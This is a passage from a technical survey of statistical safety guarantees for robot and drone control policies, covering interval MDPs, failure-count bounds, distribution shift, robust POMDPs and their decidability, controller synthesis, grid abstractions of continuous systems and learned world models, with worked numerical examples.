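In the drone benchmark, the guaranteed upper bound on the failure probability was λ = 0.290. The policy's highest true failure probability in the test environments was 0.289, so using learned intervals raised the bound very little. The policy's failure probability exceeded λ in 0.3% of 1,000 new environments, well below the limit of 2.7%. For a vehicle with unreliable communication channels, λ was 0.223 and the highest true failure probability was 0.215. The failure probability exceeded λ in 0.4% of new environments.

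The engineer can lower λ by leaving out a fixed number of the worst environments, but this increases ε. Leaving out five of the 300 raises ε to 0.052, and leaving out ten raises it to 0.075. The observed shares for the drone were 0.023 and 0.057, respectively.

The guarantee is valid for any policy, including a bad one. On the vehicle benchmark, a reinforcement learning method produced a policy that failed with probability 0.9998 in its worst test environment, and this was certified correctly. On another benchmark, the policy from the same learning method needed about a quarter as many steps as the policy from interval models.

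The tight bounds required up to a million runs in each environment. This is feasible in a simulator but not with a real drone, because the weather would change long before the runs were finished. The experiments also used the corrected Wilson intervals, which are less safe than Clopper–Pearson intervals when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

### Counting crashes instead of learning a model

Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, replace the interval MDPs with a count of failures. They run the finished policy many times in each sampled environment and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability there. They combine these bounds in much the same way, but divide δ further so that the program can see the data before choosing how many wrong bounds to permit.

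This method needs no knowledge of the states or transitions, so it also works for systems with continuous states. The experiments included simulated walking robots whose mass and size varied between environments. On a grid world with two slippery bridges, the method gave tighter guarantees than interval MDPs built from the same data, which consisted of 1,000 runs in each of 200 environments. The advantage grew on a larger grid, where the interval method had to divide its permitted error among more transitions.

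The number of runs still limits how low λ can be. If a policy never crashes in 1,000 runs, its crash probability is at most 0.0092 at the 99.99% confidence used for each environment. Counting also requires a clear result for every run. A robot that has driven safely for an hour may crash later, so the engineer has to set a deadline or count unfinished runs as failures. An interval MDP can bound the probability of ever crashing without either.

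A guarantee about environments also limits the risk of a single run in a new environment. The earlier formula for the assessor's doubt about a protection system puts this risk at no more than λ + ε − λε, which is about 0.04 when λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.03. Here ε is a share of real environments rather than a degree of belief.

The engineer can also bound this average directly by making one run in each of many environments. If 299 such runs all end safely, the crash probability of the next run in a new environment is at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Extra runs in the same environment don't count as independent trials, since they share its weather. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) also bounds an average, the expected cost of a robot's policy over new environments. Unlike the guarantee with a separate ε, such an average doesn't show whether the risk is spread over all days or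 concentrated on a few.

### When the next environment comes from a different population

All these guarantees assume that the sampled environments are independent and come from the same population as the next environment. Consecutive days are often not independent. If the weather changes only once a week, 100 consecutive days contain about 14 independent draws, and the guaranteed share falls from 97% to about 81%.

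A change in the population can make the guarantee false. Badings and colleagues repeated their drone experiment with northbound wind twice as likely as wind in other directions. With 99.99% confidence, the drone could then meet the requirement on at most 83.2% of days. A guarantee of 90.6% based on the original weather would therefore have been false under the new conditions, and a larger sample of the original weather would not have revealed this.

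To transfer a guarantee from one population to another, the engineer needs a limit on how much the populations differ. If their total variation distance is at most d, the share of environments that satisfy the bound can fall by at most d. For example, if d were 0.10, a guarantee for 97% of summer days would cover at least 87% of winter days. *Adversarially and Distributionally Robust Virtual Energy Storage Systems via the Scenario Approach* (2025) uses the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far the parameters move, and says that proving any guarantee is extremely difficult without a link between the populations.

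If only the mix of environments changes, the engineer can give each sampled environment a new weight. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey of related statistical methods, describes such weighted guarantees. These guarantees don't help if the same weather has a different effect, for instance because a rotor has worn out.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tested both kinds of change on machine-learning classifiers that may decline to answer. When 30% of requests fell outside a classifier's subject area, compared with 6.25% in the evaluation data, only 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered fewer than half of the requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct answers had changed but the requests looked the same, because there was no difference in the requests to correct for. Even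 after 2,000 checks, monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

The drone can also stop when its surroundings no longer behave as expected. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) presents a method that learns to detect such changes and abstain, with PAC guarantees that require no assumptions about the size of the change. This helps only if stopping is safe. A delivery robot can usually pull over, but a drone above a crowd may have nowhere to land.

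## Policies that cannot observe the full state

A drone that can't observe the wind may pick the dangerous side of a tower. A robot may also be unable to observe things that change during a run, such as whether its brakes still work or whether a car is waiting around the corner. Such problems are usually modeled as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP with a rule that assigns an observation to every state. The agent sees only the observation, so it can't distinguish states with the same observation. The definition also covers noisy sensors, because the latest sensor reading can be part of the state.

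### Beliefs and finite-state controllers

If all the probabilities are known, the agent can use Bayes' rule to compute its belief, which is the probability of each state given everything it has done and observed. Suppose the delivery robot's brakes wear out during a trip with probability 0.2. A warning light comes on with probability 0.8 if the brakes are worn and 0.1 if they are fine, so it comes on with probability 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. If it does, the belief that the brakes are worn rises from 0.2 to 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67. If the light stays off, the belief falls to 0.04/0.76, or about 0.05.

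The belief contains everything about the past that matters for the future. A program can therefore treat beliefs as the states of a new MDP, called the belief MDP. In the example, this MDP moves to the belief 0.67 with probability 0.24 and to the belief 0.05 with probability 0.76. The agent always knows its own belief, so the belief MDP is fully observable, but it can have infinitely many states.

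A finite-state controller is a simpler kind of policy with a fixed number of memory states. It chooses each action from its memory state and the current observation, then updates its memory. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a grid of twelve squares that sees only the colour of its square. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. A controller with four memory states moves right three times and then goes up and down between two safe squares forever. The probability that all three moves to the right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the risk of entering a bad square is at most 0.271.

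### Why the belief becomes uncertain too

Now suppose the engineer knows only that the brakes wear out with a probability x between 0.1 and 0.5. If the light comes on, the belief that they are worn is 0.47 for x = 0.1 and 0.89 for x = 0.5. The right belief depends on x, which the robot never observes. The robot therefore doesn't know which state of the belief MDP it is in, and the usual reduction fails.

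A program could track the whole range of beliefs and assume the worst one before each decision. The resulting bound would be valid but might be too high, because nature could choose x after the light has come on or stayed off, even though the brakes wore out before that. According to Bovy and colleagues, one earlier method avoids this problem by assuming the agent can observe nature's past choices.

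### When nature has to commit

When the agent observes the full state, static and dynamic uncertainty give the same worst-case probability of reaching an unsafe state if the uncertainty is rectangular, meaning that every state and action has its own uncertainty set. This is because the agent needs no memory, so changing the transition probabilities over time can't make the worst case worse. An agent that can't see the full state usually needs memory, and Bovy and colleagues proved that the two worst cases can then differ even when the uncertainty is rectangular.

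The proof uses a small example with rewards between 0 and 200. A safety version can replace these rewards with crash probabilities. A robot enters a dark tunnel through gate A or gate B, each with probability 0.5. Gate A leads to bay 1 with probability 0.9 and to bay 2 with probability 0.1, while gate B always leads to bay 2. The robot remembers the gate but can't see which bay it is in. It then slides to one of two spots in the bay, again without seeing which, and has to turn left or right. The unknown probabilities p and q both lie between 0.1 and 0.9.

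| Bay | Probability of this spot | Crash probability, left | Crash probability, right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 − p | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | q | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 − q | 0.5 | 1 |

If nature has to fix p and q at the start, the robot's best policy is to turn left with probability 1/3 after gate A and 0.7 after gate B. Its risk is then 0.667 for all values of p and q. A higher q lowers the risk after gate A and raises it by the same amount after gate B. No policy can guarantee a lower risk, because nature can choose p = q = 1/3, which makes the risk 0.667 whatever the robot does.

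If nature can choose q after the robot has passed the gate, the effects no longer cancel. Nature picks 0.1 after gate A and 0.9 after gate B, which raises this policy's risk to 0.687. The robot's best policy is now to turn left with probability 2/3 after gate B, which guarantees a risk of at most 0.6725. In the original rewards, the two values are 66⅔ and 65½.

Bovy and colleagues also describe cases in between, using what they call stickiness, a rule for when each unknown probability becomes fixed. In one example, a city tries out different places for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones. The detection probability can change while the city is moving the monitors, but stays the same once they are in place. They also extended the tunnel example so that some transitions share a probability. The lowest crash risk that can be guaranteed there is 0.630 if nature fixes the probabilities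 at the start, 0.646 if it never fixes them, and 0.641 if each becomes fixed as soon as it may have affected a transition.

The lowest guaranteed risk can also depend on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing the transition probabilities, as in the earlier example with two actions and one shared probability.

Bovy and colleagues classified six published methods for robust POMDPs by these assumptions. Four let nature change its choice and see the agent's action, and two make nature commit at the start without seeing the action. One of the four defines its problem with a single fixed model but solves the version in which the model can change. An engineer comparing bounds from different methods therefore has to check first that the methods solve the same problem.

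Bovy and colleagues proved that, over a limited number of steps, the lowest expected cost the agent can guarantee always equals the highest that nature can force. Whether this also holds for discounted rewards over unlimited time is still an open problem.

### What no algorithm can decide

A robust POMDP can be converted into a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players and chance determine the next state and neither player necessarily sees the full state. Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) showed in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the conversion also works in the opposite direction. Their result assumes dynamic uncertainty and a separate polytope for each state and action.

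The conversion from the robust POMDP to the game adds a state for every state-action pair, where nature picks a corner of the polytope. Nature can reach every other point by choosing between corners at random. Both conversions increase the size of the model only linearly, so known results about the games carry over to robust POMDPs. The table shows three of these results.

| Question | Everyone sees the state | The agent doesn't |
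|---|---|---|
| Can the agent avoid unsafe states with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete |
| Can the agent reach a goal with probability 1? | Linear time | EXPTIME-complete if nature sees the state, otherwise open |
| Can the agent keep its risk at or below λ? | In both NP and coNP | Undecidable |

EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest that a program can solve in exponential time. A problem in both NP and coNP has short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers. The linear times apply when the input lists every corner of every polytope. For probability intervals, this list can be exponentially long.

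Whether a policy can avoid unsafe states with certainty is decidable because the agent only has to track which states are possible, not how probable they are. There are finitely many sets of possible states, but 20 states that the agent cannot tell apart can form more than a million sets.

A safety guarantee needs the bound λ, and the problem with this bound is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every model and every λ. This holds even when all probabilities are known.

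Chakraborty and colleagues proved that when the probabilities are known and some policy has a risk below λ, some finite-state controller does too. With probability 1, a run that stays safe forever reaches a belief from which the agent can avoid unsafe states with certainty. A controller can therefore copy the original policy for a large but finite number of steps, then switch to a policy that is certain to be safe and needs only finite memory. A program that tries larger and larger controllers will eventually find one that works if one exists, but will run forever if none does.

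A deadline makes the question decidable, but it remains difficult. For POMDPs with known probabilities and a limited number of steps, it is PSPACE-complete.

### Verifying a fixed controller

Checking a controller is much easier than finding the best one. The program combines the model and the controller into a product, whose states are pairs of a model state s and a memory state n. If the controller takes action a in memory state n with probability δ(a | n, z) after observation z, and moves to memory state n′ with probability η(n′ | n, z), the product moves from (s, n) to (s′, n′) with probability

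η(n′ | n, z) · Σ δ(a | n, z) · P(s′ | s, a)

where the sum runs over actions a. No choices remain, so with known probabilities the product is an ordinary Markov chain, and a program can compute its risk in polynomial time.

When each state and action has its own uncertainty set, the program uses robust value iteration on the product. Suppose each move of the robot on the coloured grid succeeds with a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. In the worst case, the three moves to the right all succeed with probability 0.85³ = 0.614, so the risk is at most 0.386.

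The product contains a copy of each model state for every memory state, and robust value iteration chooses the worst probabilities for each copy separately. In the tunnel example, the controller needs two memory states to remember the gate, so the product has two copies of bay 2. For the policy that is best under static uncertainty, robust value iteration uses q = 0.1 in one copy and q = 0.9 in the other, which gives a risk of 0.687. If q is a fixed property of the tunnel, the true risk is 0.667. The computed risk is still a valid upper bound, because letting q differ between copies can raise the worst-case risk but never lower it.

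The engineer can reduce the excess by choosing the policy with the lowest bound on the product. That policy has a risk of 0.6725 under both assumptions. Parameter lifting, described earlier for shared parameters, also reduces the excess. Splitting the range of q into four pieces limits the difference between the two copies to at most 0.2 and lowers the bound for the original policy from 0.687 to 0.672. A controller without memory creates no copies, so it doesn't have this problem.

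### Searching for a controller in interval models

To find a good controller, a program must choose the action probabilities and compute the resulting risks at the same time. The equations multiply these two kinds of unknowns, which makes the problem non-convex. There are also infinitely many equations, because they must hold for every distribution in the uncertainty set.

Suilen, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, consider policies without memory. They replace the infinitely many constraints with one for each corner of the uncertainty set, and approximate the non-convex problem with a convex one around the current policy. Solving the convex problem gives a new policy, and robust value iteration computes that policy's exact worst case. The method repeats the approximation around each new policy until the worst case meets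 the requirement.

They tested the method on a model with 175,861 states, in which an aircraft has to avoid another aircraft for 40 seconds. In the three cases tested, the sensors report correctly with a probability of exactly 0.95, between 0.90 and 0.95, and between 0.75 and 0.95. For a collision probability of at most 0.07, the solver found a policy in 137, 637 and 1,314 seconds, respectively. For a limit of 0.05, it took 274 and 1,476 seconds in the first two cases and found no policy within an hour in the third. This doesn't prove that no such policy exists, because the search is local.

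The number of corners of an uncertainty set can grow exponentially with the number of next states. In *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs*, Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2020) avoid listing the corners by using linear programming duality, which replaces the worst case over the set with a few extra variables and linear constraints. They also add memory by forming the product of the POMDP and a controller's memory before the search.

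The program uses sequential convex programming. It replaces each product of two unknowns with a linear approximation that is accurate near the current policy, and solves the resulting linear program within a small region around that policy. Then it verifies the new policy with the original constraints. If the new policy is better, the program accepts it and enlarges the region. Otherwise, it shrinks the region and tries again. If the region becomes too small, the program returns a policy that misses the requirement, so the engineer has to check the verified value.

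One of their tests involves a spacecraft that can switch between 36 orbits to stay away from other objects. It observes its position only roughly, and the probabilities of locating objects correctly and of switching to the intended orbit lie between 0.50 and 0.95. The policy without memory switched orbits 17 times and took 375 steps on average, while the one with five memory states switched four times and took 188 steps. Policies computed for fixed probabilities raised the chance of a close encounter by up to 60 percentage points when the probabilities could vary.

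A second test used a larger aircraft model with 476,009 states. One policy was computed for an intruder that accelerates in one direction with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. When that range was 0.2 to 0.8, the policy's probability of avoiding a collision was only 0.55. The paper reports success probabilities of 0.997, 0.976 and 0.76 for the policies computed for the widest, middle and narrowest ranges, respectively. These are probably in reverse order, since a policy that succeeds with probability 0.997 for the widest range does at least as well for the narrower ones.

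The earlier method from 2020 ran out of memory on all three full-size aircraft models and on all but the smallest spacecraft model. The two methods performed similarly on small models.

### Searching with a list of candidate models

Hidden-model POMDPs replace the intervals with a finite list of POMDPs that have the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model, but the agent isn't told which. Hidden-model POMDPs are the partially observable version of multi-environment MDPs.

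For a fixed controller, a program can analyse each model on the list separately, so the transition probabilities can't change between memory states. The worst value over the list is then exact for static uncertainty. If the list is long, the tool PAYNT finds the worst model without checking each one.

RFPG, a method from 2025, uses this check to improve a controller. It repeatedly finds the model in which the current controller does worst and changes the controller's probabilities in the direction that helps most in that model. Each step requires a calculation over the full state space, which becomes slow for large models.

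In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) replace this calculation with simulation. Their program, Lexpop, uses reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which has a continuous memory. It then builds a small finite-state controller that imitates the network, and PAYNT finds the model on the list for which the controller performs worst. Lexpop adds this model to its training set and continues training. Pessimistic iterative planning, which Galesloot and colleagues introduced in 2024 for robust POMDPs, also uses recurrent networks to find controllers, but trains the networks on approximate solutions computed from the model.

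The table compares RFPG with the version of Lexpop that uses a second network to build the controller. Each method had one hour per run, and each value is the average of the middle half of ten runs. Higher rewards are better.

| Benchmark | States | Models | Quantity | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | Reward | 299 | 295 |
| Obstacles | 380 | 12,000 | Reward | −205 | −218 |
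| Network | about 4,000 | 140 | Reward | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Drone | about 44,000 | 3,200 | Failure probability | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| Avoid, large | about 45,000 | 7,056 | Reward | −228 | −171 |
| Moving obstacles | about 262,000 | 400 | Reward | −2,114 | −87 |

RFPG was better on the two smallest models and Lexpop on the rest. For the drone and the moving obstacles, RFPG was so slow that Hudák and colleagues had to limit its controllers to a single memory state. Lexpop's training became unstable when it added random models from the list instead of the worst ones.

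The values in the table are verified worst cases over all models on the list, but they apply only to the extracted controllers. Hudák and colleagues tested the neural networks with just 512 simulated runs. In a drone task with a single known model, the network succeeded in about 61% of runs, while the extracted controller had a verified success probability of 0.58. An operator who wants the guarantee has to use the controller, even if the network seems to perform better. With long lists of models, extraction can lose more performance because the controller needs more memory.

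All these methods verify the policy they return, but they don't prove that it is close to the best one. A verified failure probability of 0.41 could mean that the task is dangerous or that the search missed a safer policy. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák et al., 2025) presents a method that can tell which is true for a finite set of models and a restricted form of policy, such as a small decision tree. A logic solver fixes some of the policy's decisions, and a model checker computes the best possible result when the other decisions are left free. If even that result fails the requirement, the method rules out every policy with those fixed decisions at once. It continues until it finds a policy that meets the requirement or has ruled out all of them.

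### Hidden states in the data

None of these synthesis methods builds its uncertainty set from data. Suilen et al. and Cubuktepe et al. both leave learning to future work. The confidence intervals described earlier require a count of each transition, which can't be taken from a log of observations because the log doesn't show which state the system was in.

Even unlimited data may not determine a model's probabilities when part of the state is hidden. Suppose a robot can't observe whether the road is wet, and 5.5% of its trips end in a crash. In one model, the road is wet on half of all trips, and the crash probability is 0.01 when it is dry and 0.10 when it is wet. In another, the road is wet on a tenth of all trips, and the crash probabilities are 0 and 0.55. If the road's condition varies independently from trip to trip, both models assign the same probability to any log of crashes, so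 more trips won't show which is right. In a month when the road is always wet, however, the crash probability per trip would be 0.10 in the first model and 0.55 in the second.

One solution is to record the hidden state during development, using a simulator or extra sensors that the finished robot won't have. The engineer can then build confidence intervals as before, including intervals for the robot's own sensor readings. With confidence 1 − δ, the worst case over the product is a valid bound for every controller.

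Without such records, the engineer can still bound a finished controller's crash probability by running it on many independent trips and counting crashes, whatever the hidden states are. The bound applies only to that controller under the test conditions, so testing a different controller requires new trips.

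## Finite models of continuous systems with unknown dynamics

The position and speed of a drone vary continuously, so a program can't store a transition probability for every state. But it can divide the states into cells and treat each cell as one state of an interval MDP. Some versions of this method don't require the drone's equations of motion.

### From a continuous system to an interval MDP

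Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, present a software tool that automates the whole procedure:

1. Choose a bounded region and divide it into cells, each entirely safe or entirely unsafe.
2. Add one state for everything outside the region, and treat it as unsafe.
3. Choose a finite set of control inputs as the actions.
4. For each cell, action and next cell, find limits on the transition probability that hold for every point in the first cell.
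5. Solve the resulting interval MDP with robust value iteration.
6. During operation, find the cell that contains the current state and apply the action the policy chose for that cell.

Suppose a drone hovers beside a wall, and at each step a gust moves it towards or away from the wall by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. One cell contains all distances from 1 to 1.5 metres. The probability of hitting the wall at the next step is 0.0228 from 1 metre away and 0.0013 from 1.5 metres away, so the interval for the transition from this cell to the wall runs from 0.0013 to 0.0228.

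Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, state the probabilistic alternating simulation relation that makes the final bound valid. The starting states of the real system and the interval MDP must match, and every point must have the same labels, such as "unsafe", as its cell. For every point in a cell and every action, the true probabilities of the next cells must form one of the distributions that the interval MDP allows there. Some choice of allowed distributions then reproduces the real system's behavior, so the system's risk under a policy lies between the best and worst cases that the interval MDP gives for that policy.

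The drone may be 1.1 metres from the wall on one visit to the cell and 1.4 metres on the next, so its crash probability differs between visits even if the wind never changes. The uncertainty is therefore dynamic, and a bound with a deadline has to allow for these differences.

Riccardi and colleagues also let each action stand for a set of similar inputs. The intervals must then cover every input in the set, which widens them, but a second controller can pick the input in the set that uses the least energy without invalidating the bound. In their example, the model of a car, whose state is its position and heading, has 4,400 cells and 35 such actions.

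### Known dynamics and recorded noise

The example assumes that the engineer knows the equations of motion and the distribution of the gusts, so the width of the drone's interval comes entirely from grouping many points into one cell. Using smaller cells can reduce this width, but collecting more data can't. For a cell from 1 to 1.25 metres, the interval runs from 0.0062 to 0.0228.

If the engineer knows how a gust moves the drone but not how often strong gusts occur, the probability interval also widens because the gust frequencies must be estimated. In 2023, Badings, Romao and colleagues used recorded noise to compute such intervals. For each recorded gust, their program computes where it would take every point in the cell. Suppose that 23 of 1,000 gusts push the drone at least 1 metre towards the wall, and one of these pushes it at least 1.5 metres. Then between 1 and 23 of the gusts cause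 a crash, depending on where in the cell the drone is. The lower 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for 1 gust and the upper limit for 23 give a crash probability between 0.00003 and 0.034.

The program can reuse the same 1,000 gusts for every cell and action if the wind doesn't depend on where the drone is. The method also assumes that the equations are correct and the gusts are independent. If a worn motor makes the drone drift further than the equations predict, the program counts too few crashes, and recording more gusts doesn't correct this. If strong gusts come in groups, the crash probability just after a strong gust may be above the interval.

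### Gaussian-process regression

When the equations are also unknown, that uncertainty is a third source of width in the transition-probability intervals. Gaussian-process regression estimates the equations from recorded transitions. For every state, it gives a predicted next state and a margin of error, which is small near recorded states and grows with distance from them. The program then looks for the highest and lowest transition probabilities over all points in the cell and all predictions within the margin. If the margin is 0.1 metres and the gusts have the known normal distribution, the upper limit on the drone's crash probability rises from 0.023 to 0.036.

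The margin is valid only if the true equations are no rougher than the regression assumes. A narrow downdraught between two recorded positions could violate this assumption without showing up in the data. The noise must also meet certain conditions. *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (Zhang and Soudjani, 2025) discusses two such regression methods, both of which assume that the noise is added to the predicted movement. One requires a limit on the size of the noise, and the other requires extreme values to be about as rare as under a normal distribution. If very strong gusts are more common than that, both the predictions and their margins can be wrong.

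### A known Lipschitz constant

DARSY requires neither the equations nor the noise distribution. It needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how quickly two nearby copies of the system can move apart:

|f(x₁, u, η) − f(x₂, u, η)| ≤ L · |x₁ − x₂|

Here f gives the next state, u is the control input and η is the noise, which is the same for both copies.

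The program simulates one step many times from the centre of a cell. If the furthest point of the cell is a distance r from the centre, a drone starting anywhere in the cell with the same noise would land within L · r of the simulated result. The program draws a ball of radius L · r around each result and counts how many balls lie entirely inside a given next cell and how many touch it. It then computes Clopper–Pearson limits from the two counts.

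For the drone beside the wall, r is 0.25 metres and the true L is 1, because a given gust moves every point the same distance. With L = 1, the counts are again 1 and 23, so the interval is the same as with known equations. If the engineer can justify only L = 2, the balls have a radius of 0.5 metres, about 67 of them touch the wall, and the upper limit rises to 0.084.

If L is too small, the bound can be false. With L = 0.5, about 12 balls touch the wall, which gives an upper limit of 0.021, below the true probability of 0.023 at the edge of the cell. More simulations make this worse, because the upper limit then approaches 0.012.

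Badings and colleagues suggest taking L from expert knowledge or from worst-case reasoning about the equations. An engineer can also estimate it from data, but only with further assumptions about smoothness, because without them the behaviour could change sharply between sampled points.

### What DARSY certifies

DARSY divides δ among all the intervals, so even cells that the system never reaches can weaken the guarantee considerably. In a model with a million intervals and 99.9% confidence, a next cell that never occurs in 10,000 samples still has an upper limit of about 0.002. With 100 such cells, nature can move a total probability of about 0.2 into them.

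DARSY reduces this problem in two ways. It uses a first batch of samples to select the likely next cells, then computes intervals for them from a second, independent batch. Any transition outside the selected cells counts as unsafe. DARSY can also group neighbouring cells into blocks and compute an additional interval for each block. If the 100 cells form one block that the system never reaches, the limit for the whole block is about 0.002.

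Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on ten systems with 13 requirements in total. The table shows certified upper limits on the failure probability for six of these at 99.9% confidence. Where there is a goal, never reaching it counts as failure. The columns give the number of samples for each cell and action, and only the last uses blocks.

| Benchmark | Dimensions | States | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100,000, blocks |
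|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, reach a goal | 1 | 1,002 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.262 |
| Pendulum, normal noise | 2 | 40,201 | 1 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.257 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 250,501 | 0.945 | 0.230 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Car, sequence of tasks | 2 | 901 | 0.526 | 0.063 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Car, reach a goal | 3 | 127,501 | 0.644 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Temperature, stay in range | 4 | 20,737 | 0.383 | 0.042 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

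In the sequence of tasks, a car that has driven through a wet area must cross a carpet before reaching its goal. The mountain car needs many samples because small errors add up over the many steps it takes to reach the top of its hill. Blocks help most with the first two benchmarks, whose normally distributed noise can carry the system into many cells with small probabilities. With bounded noise, the pendulum's certified limit was 0.008 at 100,000 samples, even without blocks.

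For the mountain car, 100,000 samples per pair add up to about 75 billion simulated steps. DARSY ran these in only 17 minutes on a laptop, but nobody could collect that much data from a real vehicle, so the guarantee applies to the simulator.

### Growth with dimension

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. DARSY's temperature benchmarks use 12 cells per dimension, which gives 144 cells in two dimensions, 1,728 in three and 20,736 in four. The number of transitions grows by a factor of about 140 per dimension, from about 21,000 to 3 million to 430 million. At that rate, a six-dimensional model would have about 8 trillion transitions. A drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation take 12 variables, and 12 cells for each would give about 9 trillion cells.

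Reducing the grouping error also requires a much larger model. Halving the width of every cell in d dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵈ. Each cell can then lead to 2ᵈ times as many next cells, so the number of transitions grows by a factor of about 4ᵈ, or about 256 in four dimensions.

Zhang and Soudjani studied how the need for data grows when even the Lipschitz constant is unknown. Their method estimates the distribution of the next state from recorded transitions, giving more weight to those that started nearby, and estimates the Lipschitz constant from the same data. They proved that with n recorded transitions, the errors in both estimates shrink in proportion to

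n^(−1/(3 + d))

Halving the error therefore takes 2³⁺ᵈ times as much data, which is 32 times as much in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six.

This result holds as n grows without limit. The proof drops terms that become negligible for large n, so it doesn't provide a valid λ for a particular data set. It also assumes that the recorded starting states are spread uniformly over the region and that the probability density of the next state is smooth. Several DARSY benchmarks have noise with a triangular density, whose corners violate the smoothness condition. Zhang and Soudjani give only a weaker bound for such cases.

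### Certificates without cells

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* doesn't use cells. The engineer must know the equations of motion and the exact set of possible disturbances, but not how likely each one is. The method first looks for a set of states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. It then uses sampled disturbances to find a function of the state that grows by a fixed factor with probability at least 1 − ε at each step, until the system enters this set. If entering it takes at most K such steps, the system stays safe forever with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For ε = 0.03 and K = 5, the risk is at most 0.14. In two dimensions, a polynomial of degree 4 requires about 1,530 sampled disturbances at 99.9% confidence. On a six-dimensional benchmark, the method took 519 seconds and certified a risk of at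 most 0.2 for 19% of the safe region, while the set that the system can't leave covers 6.5%. The guarantee fails if a real gust is stronger than the assumed disturbances, because it can push the system out of this set. If disturbances can push the system out of every set of safe states, as the normally distributed gusts beside the wall can, the probability of staying safe forever is zero.

### Certifying the policy directly

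An engineer can also use the interval MDP just to find a policy, then bound that policy's risk by testing it. With 1,000 samples per cell and action, DARSY could certify only that its mountain-car policy fails with probability at most 0.945, at 99.9% confidence. But none of 1,000 simulated runs of this policy failed, which by the Clopper–Pearson formula bounds the failure probability at 0.007 with the same confidence. This test doesn't require a Lipschitz constant.

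When data are scarce, the engineer may not want to set some aside for testing. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that uses the same data to choose a policy and certify it. The method works with any program that computes a policy from data, including one that builds and solves an interval MDP. Each data item is a starting state and a complete sequence of disturbances. Pick-to-Learn replays all the items under an initial policy, moves the one with the worst crash into a training set, and computes a new policy from that set. It repeats this until no item outside the training set leads to a crash.

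If the training set ends up with k of the N items, the crash probability on a new item is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, where ε solves

(δ/N) · Σ [(m choose k) / (N choose k)] · (1 − ε)^−(N − m) = 1

and the sum runs from m = k to N − 1. For 1,000 items and 95% confidence, ε is 0.022 if the training set has 10 items and 0.073 if it has 50. A small training set gives a better bound because the policy depends on only a few items and works on all the others.

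Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method on the related problem of finding a small region that contains the final state of a vibrating system with high probability. With 2,000 samples, Pick-to-Learn produced regions more than 10% smaller than methods that set data aside, for the same guaranteed probability. But if new simulations are quick to run, a separate test is simpler and can give a tighter bound. For example, 500 new runs without a crash give an upper limit of 0.006 on the probability of a crash, at 95% confidence.

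Pick-to-Learn and the interval MDP give guarantees about different things:

| | Interval MDP built by DARSY | Pick-to-Learn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | A separate bound for every cell | An average over the starting states in the data |
| Policies | Every policy defined on the cells | The policy it returns |
| Length of a run | Can be unlimited | Limited to the length of the recorded disturbances |
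| Noise within a run | Must be independent from step to step | Can depend on earlier noise |
| Knowledge of the dynamics | A valid Lipschitz constant | A way to replay the same noise under a new policy |

The difference in starting states matters if some are much more dangerous than others. Suppose 2% of the recorded runs start in a narrow alley. With ε = 0.022, Pick-to-Learn's guarantee would still hold if the drone crashed every time it started there. An interval MDP gives the cells in the alley their own bounds, so the engineer could see that the interval MDP can't guarantee safety from there.

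## Learned world models and AI agents

Twelve state variables are far too many for a grid of cells, and a camera image has thousands. World models, which are usually neural networks that predict what will follow from an action in the current situation, can handle such inputs. But an engineer can't build confidence intervals for them by counting transitions from each state, because a robot almost never sees exactly the same image twice. The engineer can instead measure the model's average prediction error on recorded data.

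### When a policy leaves the recorded data

A world model with a low average error can still be very wrong in situations that are rare in the recorded data. Suppose a model is perfect on the main road and completely wrong on a side street, which accounts for one in 1,000 recorded steps. Its average error, measured in total variation distance, is 0.001. If a policy always takes the side street, the error is 1 at every step there.

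Planning makes this more likely, because it favours actions whose results the model overrates. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the policy that collected the data almost never entered a region where every action has a negative reward. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 there, so the policy that is best in the model goes straight to that region.

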